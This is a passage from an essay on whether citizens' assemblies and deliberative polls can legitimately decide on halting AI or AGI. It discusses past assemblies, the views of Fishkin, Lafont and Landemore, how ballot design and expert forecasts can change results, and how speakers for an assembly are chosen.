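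| South Korean deliberation, 2026 | 200, recruited by random dialling | Income, jobs and services in the "AI era" | Not on the programme |

The two groups known to have discussed a halt are also the two whose material clearly covered extreme risks. Groups may discuss a halt only when organisers put such risks on the programme, but two cases can't establish this, especially as the members of one group had paid to discuss AI's dangers.

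Participants in the French consultations proposed banning AI outright without any briefing on extinction, because they were angry about lost jobs and misuse. Calls to halt all AI can evidently arise from everyday complaints. Calls to halt AGI may be different, since none appeared among the published ideas of either consultation, and few people are likely to propose stopping a technology that nobody has described to them. Worry alone doesn't seem to be enough to prompt such a call. Most respondents to the Swiss questionnaire feared uncontrollable AI, yet the members drawn from them wrote no proposal aimed directly at preventing it.

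Another possible reason the Swiss members did not ask for a halt is that they addressed their proposals mainly to Swiss institutions, and none of the companies with the most capable models is Swiss. They could have wanted the whole world to stop building AGI and still have seen little point in asking the Swiss government for it. The British panel, which met beside an international summit, and Project Save the World's members, who thought about the world as a whole, both recommended global bodies. An assembly makes only a few recommendations, so it may not use one to ask for a halt unless it believes its audience could bring one about.

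To separate these explanations, an organiser would need to run several assemblies with the same recruitment and length, varying whether they include a session on extreme risk and whether they advise a national government or an international body. Nobody has done this, probably because four days of expert hearings for 40 people are expensive.

These cases can't be counted as votes on a halt. The German jury had no reason to consider one, the Swiss assembly could have raised the idea but had no session on it, and the British panel considered it and left it out. None is known to have voted down a halt. Counting them as three rejections would be the same mistake as counting Project Save the World's "ideally" as an endorsement.

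### What small groups can and cannot show

Groups of this size cannot measure public support, even if they are asked about a halt. A group of 40 has a large margin of error, and most assemblies publish agreed texts without saying how many members favoured each one. The Swiss report's 20 proposals, for example, could each have had the support of 39 members or of 21.

Defenders of assemblies reply that measuring support is a job for polls. Polls give "only broad indicators" of how people judge a proposal, according to the introduction to an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). The organisers of the People's Panel likewise valued a small group's depth of insight over a poll's numbers. An assembly can show why people want or reject a halt and what would change their minds. Assemblies are also "exceptionally well suited" to deciding how much risk to accept,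 according to *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026).

Project Save the World's session is a good example of this, although its members were unrepresentative. Von Herzen argued early on that a ban on dangerous AI would be harder to enforce than a nuclear treaty, because outsiders can't easily detect what a developer is doing. Others kept raising the need for monitoring, and he later pointed out that training large models takes so much electricity that satellites could detect the heat from the buildings. This partly answered his own objection, though he still didn't expect China to pause. A poll would have counted him as an opponent of a pause without recording the condition that might make one enforceable.

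Heat can show that a large computer is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Nobody in the session pointed out this limit to the reply, though a specialist like those at the Swiss assembly might have. The Swiss members had specialists and four full days, but no question about a halt to ask them.

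## Whether a citizens' deliberation can settle a question about halting AI

If the organisers of the Swiss assembly had asked about a halt, the answer would have shown what 40 people thought after four days of study. Political theorists disagree about whether such an answer also shows what the public wants, and whether a government should act on it.

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, wrote in a 1991 book that such a poll "models what the public would think" if it had a better chance to assess the questions (quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can we deliberate please*). In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, he applies this idea to disputed science, such as releasing genetically modified mosquitoes to fight malaria. Participants weigh competing goals and say what should be done, which he calls a question of political will rather than of fact. He doesn't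 expect a weekend of briefing and discussion to make them experts.

Fishkin requires the sample to resemble the population in its opinions as well as its demographics, and to be large enough to show that it does. A board with members from different sides must check both the briefing materials and the proposals. Participants must answer in confidence, so that nobody feels pressure to go along with the group, and ideally there is a control group. Fishkin rejects citizens' juries of about 25 people for questions of political will because they are too small to meet these requirements and tend to strive for consensus.

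An assembly of 40 would hardly do better, but its members write their own proposals. To combine that freedom with a representative sample, an organiser could have an assembly draft the options and a larger group vote on them.

*Deliberative Polling*, a forum post by qfrerichs (2019), recommended a deliberative poll on AGI because people answering ordinary polls had little information to base their answers on. In a survey about AI generally, 38 to 40% of respondents had no opinion or neither supported nor opposed its development, even after reading some information. Nearly eight years after the post, there is still no sign of a deliberative poll on halting AGI.

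### People who did not take part

A deliberative poll records what its participants think after debating a subject. Revel and Pénigaud point out that nobody can attribute its result to the whole population, because most people have never debated the subject in that way. If 60% of participants ended up wanting to halt AGI while ordinary polls still showed 40% support, a government that imposed a halt would be overriding the opinion most people held.

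In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) argues that people who weren't on a citizens' panel shouldn't simply follow its decision. She defines blind deference as accepting a decision without any reason to expect that you would have reached it yourself after informed thought. On her view, if a panel splits 60 to 40 on AGI, outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does.

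That seems too strong. If the sample is representative, a person picked at random has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority after the same deliberation. But people know things about themselves that the 60% figure doesn't reflect. A translator who fears for her job and a patient waiting for a new drug can both guess that they might not agree with the majority.

Lafont's point about reasons is harder to answer. She argues, using the example of editing the genes of human embryos, that people can't make a decision their own unless they know why it is right, since the same decision can rest on incompatible reasons. One panel member might vote to halt AGI for fear of extinction, and another to protect jobs. If researchers later showed that AGI was controllable, the first might want to lift the halt but the second probably wouldn't, so a government that knew only the vote count couldn't tell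 when the halt should end.

Fishkin's design partly deals with this, because organisers keep transcripts and ask participants the reasons for their views. Outsiders can then compare those reasons with their own. In a Japanese deliberative poll in 2011, support for privatising the pension system fell from 69% to 29%, apparently because participants didn't want to bear the investment risk. Someone who also dislikes such risks has a decent reason to trust that result. Defenders of the method add that a government has to listen to some majority, and that a majority that has studied the question is a better guide than one that has seen only headlines.

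Lupia doubts that deliberation should change opinions much, arguing that people already use simple cues to reach the opinions they would hold if they knew far more. *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia* says that the evidence from deliberative polls contradicts this. Lupia's view is probably least plausible for a subject like AGI, on which voters have had little time to learn whose cues to trust.

### One set of opinions and three ballots

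Revel and Pénigaud also object that participants must choose from a restricted set of options fixed in advance. In a deliberation on halting AI, changing those options can reverse the result.

Suppose 100 participants have finished deliberating. Forty want all AI development to continue. Another 35 want to stop only AGI, but would rather let all AI development continue than stop all of it. The remaining 25 want to stop all AI development, and their second choice is to stop only AGI.

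| What the ballot asks | Votes | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue" or "stop AI"? | 75 to continue, 25 to stop | A large majority opposes a halt |
| Continue, stop AGI only, or stop all AI? | 40, 35 and 25 | Continuing wins, without a majority |
| Two separate questions: stop all AI? Stop AGI? | 25 yes to the first, 60 yes to the second | A majority would halt AGI |

Each person's views are the same in every row. The first ballot counts the 35 people who would stop only AGI as content with the present course. On the second, they can choose the option they want, but the opponents of AGI split between two options, so continuing wins even though 60 people want AGI stopped. That majority appears only in the answers to the separate questions.

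The first ballot can also mislead in the other direction. If the 35 would rather give up all AI than risk AGI, they would vote to stop. The result would then be 60 to 40 for halting all AI, even though that is the first choice of only 25 people.

Organisers could let participants rank the options, but the winner may depend on how they count the rankings. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates, which also works with these three options. Four voters prefer continuing, then stopping AGI, then stopping all AI. Two prefer stopping AGI, then stopping all AI, then continuing. The last prefers stopping all AI, then stopping AGI, then continuing. Continuing wins on first choices, with four. But if an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, stopping AGI wins by nine points to eight. Few people would accept that winner, since a majority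 prefers continuing to either halt. In closer cases it is less obvious which count to use.

Fishkin's method lets organisers ask as many separate questions as they like, so they can avoid the problem if they anticipate it. South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Two options suited that question because everyone knew which reactors it meant, whereas "AI" has no such clear boundary. Japan's 2012 poll on energy after the Fukushima disaster is a better model, since participants compared several plans with different mixes of energy sources, including one without nuclear power.

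Fishkin (2018) has the advisory board draw up the list of options. If its members all treated AI and AGI as one subject, the questionnaire would probably omit a halt on AGI alone. Treating them as one is an easy mistake, and the moderator made it in the session that Peace Magazine transcribed. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, on a citizen jury about AI and energy infrastructure, examines how the method affected what members could discuss and imagine. No deliberation with a representative group appears to have put both a halt on all AI and a halt on AGI alone to the same participants, so the effect of offering them separately is unknown.

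### The case for asking the public

Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but their expertise doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear for how much benefit. Fishkin argues that if experts don't consult the public about such trade-offs, they have to get the values from somewhere, and asks why the public should live with the experts' own. Many voters seem to want to be consulted. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of voters in a poll said AI was moving too fast.

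In an August 2026 essay, Xiyue argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to judging acceptable risk and can also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would have to act, but within limits that an assembly had set in advance.

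For a halt, an assembly could decide which events should stop the training of a model, specialists could judge whether one has happened, and officials could give the order. The assembly would later review whether the specialists and officials had followed its rules. Under the superintelligence statement that Hardin reproduces, scientists would similarly judge safety and the public would decide whether it wants the technology.

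In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) put to the public the more basic question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. They define AGI as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median human. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology. They argue that it isn't enough for companies to invite "democratic inputs", because whoever invites them controls the agenda and decides where they are welcome.

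Lazar and Pascal would worry about even a safe AGI. They expect that if it were better than people at governing, people would let it make and enforce rules, then choose which tasks to pursue, and finally set society's priorities. On this argument, an assembly could reasonably refuse AGI even if every expert thought it was controllable. The argument hardly applies to translation apps, so it supports a vote on AGI much more than a vote on all AI. It is also partly a forecast of how voters and officials would behave.

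Companies develop most technologies without a vote, and elected governments can forbid the ones they dislike, so it is not "self-evidently undemocratic", as Lazar and Pascal claim, for companies to pursue AGI unilaterally. But their demand for democratic approval raises a practical problem for any ballot. Suppose that 45% of participants approve of developing AGI, 40% want to halt it, and 15% don't know. Neither option has a majority, so a majority requirement would block whichever one it applied to. The organisers would have to decide before the vote what happens when neither side wins.

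### Depth and speed

Xiyue's division of tasks sacrifices speed. An assembly can take its time over values because nobody expects it to handle an emergency, but if an emergency comes before the assembly finishes, officials will have no limits to work within. *Habermolt (2026)*, a paper on a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people, describes assemblies as expensive, slow to set up and open to only a small part of the population.

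Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, thinks panels can keep pace with AI because they can reconvene quickly. He suggests parallel juries on different aspects of AGI, including one for safety review. But one of his main examples, France's climate convention, took seven long weekends spread across 2019 and 2020. New models released over a similar period could change what a halt on "the most capable AI" would cover.

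In her August 2026 essay in Noema, Landemore would also prefer years of face-to-face deliberation but doubts there is time. She proposes starting with AI companies' chatbots, which could ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement of principles. People would then discuss and revise the draft together online, with AI facilitators. National assemblies, referendums and a global assembly would follow if time allowed, and could replace anything decided earlier. As evidence that the first stage is feasible, she cites Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in one week in 2025.

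The first stage has neither a representative sample nor discussion between participants. Landemore admits this, and adds that the values in AI models are often more extreme than the average person's, that outsiders can't easily check how a model turns answers into a text, and that companies control the models. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions without throwing them out.

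These weaknesses would matter more for a decision on a halt than for a general statement of principles. A consultation run through chatbots would miss people who refuse to use AI, who are presumably among the most likely to want all AI stopped. The companies would also be asking whether to give up their own work. A question about what AI should never do prompts people to suggest limits on its use, so someone who doesn't want anyone to build AGI might not think to say so.

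Metta Spencer, who moderated Project Save the World's inquiry, suggested a standing panel of 300 or 400 people from around the world, drawn by lot and paid to be available all year. Companies would need its approval before introducing potentially threatening AI. The panel could meet at short notice and build up knowledge, but its veto would bind billions of people who took no part in its discussions, which is the situation Lafont warns about.

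In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly on the pace of AI for another purpose, to build trust among rival companies and governments. They compare these rivals to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag but will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. On this view, rivals would accept a slower pace if they trusted one another to keep to it. Evaluators hired by the companies can't create that trust, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that every side finds credible. If an assembly could be that witness, it might help bring about a slowdown even if its verdict were a poor measure of public opinion. It wouldn't help if one rival would rather race even when the others hold back.

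### Disputed forecasts

Anyone who votes on halting AGI needs some view of how likely it is to escape control and whether other countries would observe a halt. Specialists have disagreed about both questions for years, and participants can't settle them in a few days, so their verdict may reflect the briefing more than their own preferences.

One sceptic imagined 100 randomly chosen people studying the question for several months and talking to experts. The sceptic expected them to defer to expert opinion and let AI continue at roughly its current rate, perhaps slightly slower and with more rules on matters such as job losses. Even a verdict in favour of a pause probably wouldn't have changed the sceptic's mind, because the sceptic thought people reason differently about complex public policy than about what they want in their own lives. If participants do defer in this way, the choice of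 experts could decide the result.

Participants in a citizens' deliberation depend more on experts when they consider halting only AGI than when they consider halting all AI. Most of AGI's benefits and dangers are still forecasts, whereas participants already know many of the products they would lose in a halt on all AI and some of the harms they would avoid. The AGI halt also raises the deeper questions of value.

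Fishkin's safeguards are the advisory board and the competing experts. *From Clicks to Consensus (2026)* cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate such panels through framing, though that finding is about citizens' panels in general. Fishkin also notes that the risks of nuclear power were contested in both Japan and South Korea, and that governments often have to act before anyone can be confident about the risks. But participants in those countries could consider decades of experience with reactors, and there is no comparable record for AGI.

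A balanced choice of experts is also hard to define. Giving equal time to people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't would make the smaller camp look bigger than it is. Dividing the time in proportion to their numbers would require someone to decide who counts as an expert. Staff at AI companies, for example, know the systems well but have a stake in the answer.

Another approach is to ask participants only for a value judgement. They might set a limit, say a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, above which they would want AGI halted, and leave specialists to estimate the chance. This works if all the estimates fall on the same side of the limit. Otherwise, the result can depend on how the estimates are combined. Suppose nine specialists put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10. AGI would be halted if the decision used the average, which is about 1 in 100, but not if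 it used the median, which is 1 in 10,000.

Choosing between the average and the median of experts' forecasts is partly a value judgement about how much weight to give a lone pessimist. Organisers could put that judgement to participants too, by asking whether they would halt AGI if experts agreed that the danger was small, if they agreed that it was large, and if they disagreed. People who gave the same answer in all three cases would not be relying on a forecast of the danger, and everyone's answers would stay useful as forecasts changed.

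### Speakers whom members request

Members can request speakers, which helps if the organisers have left out a point of view but also gives outsiders a way to influence the programme. In February 2025, after Missions Publiques announced its global coalition, a forum user urged scientists concerned about AI safety to appear on television and popular YouTube channels, so that members would think of them when choosing whom to hear. The user expected some governments, such as France's, to be hostile to inviting such speakers but not to refuse a request from members. The user also said funders should consider paying for films and explainers that might reach future members beforehand.

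The author feared that early assemblies could entrench opinion for a long time, and compared them to a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. That assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a distant problem.

The post also warns readers against biasing the process by making the whole assembly about safety, flooding it with applications, or presenting one account of the danger as definitive. It says they should disclose any conflict of interest. Organisers would probably remove anyone who tried to manipulate the discussion. The post also notes that some people who learn about the risks of AGI respond by wanting to join the race to build it.

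These warnings mostly concern conduct in and around the assembly rather than the publicity campaign before it. Speaking in public is legitimate, and members who ask for a well-known scientist are using their own judgement. But they can ask only for people they have heard of, and AI companies can pay for far more publicity than safety researchers can. An advisory board could reduce this advantage by inviting an opponent for each speaker members request and by publishing its reasons whenever it rejects a request.
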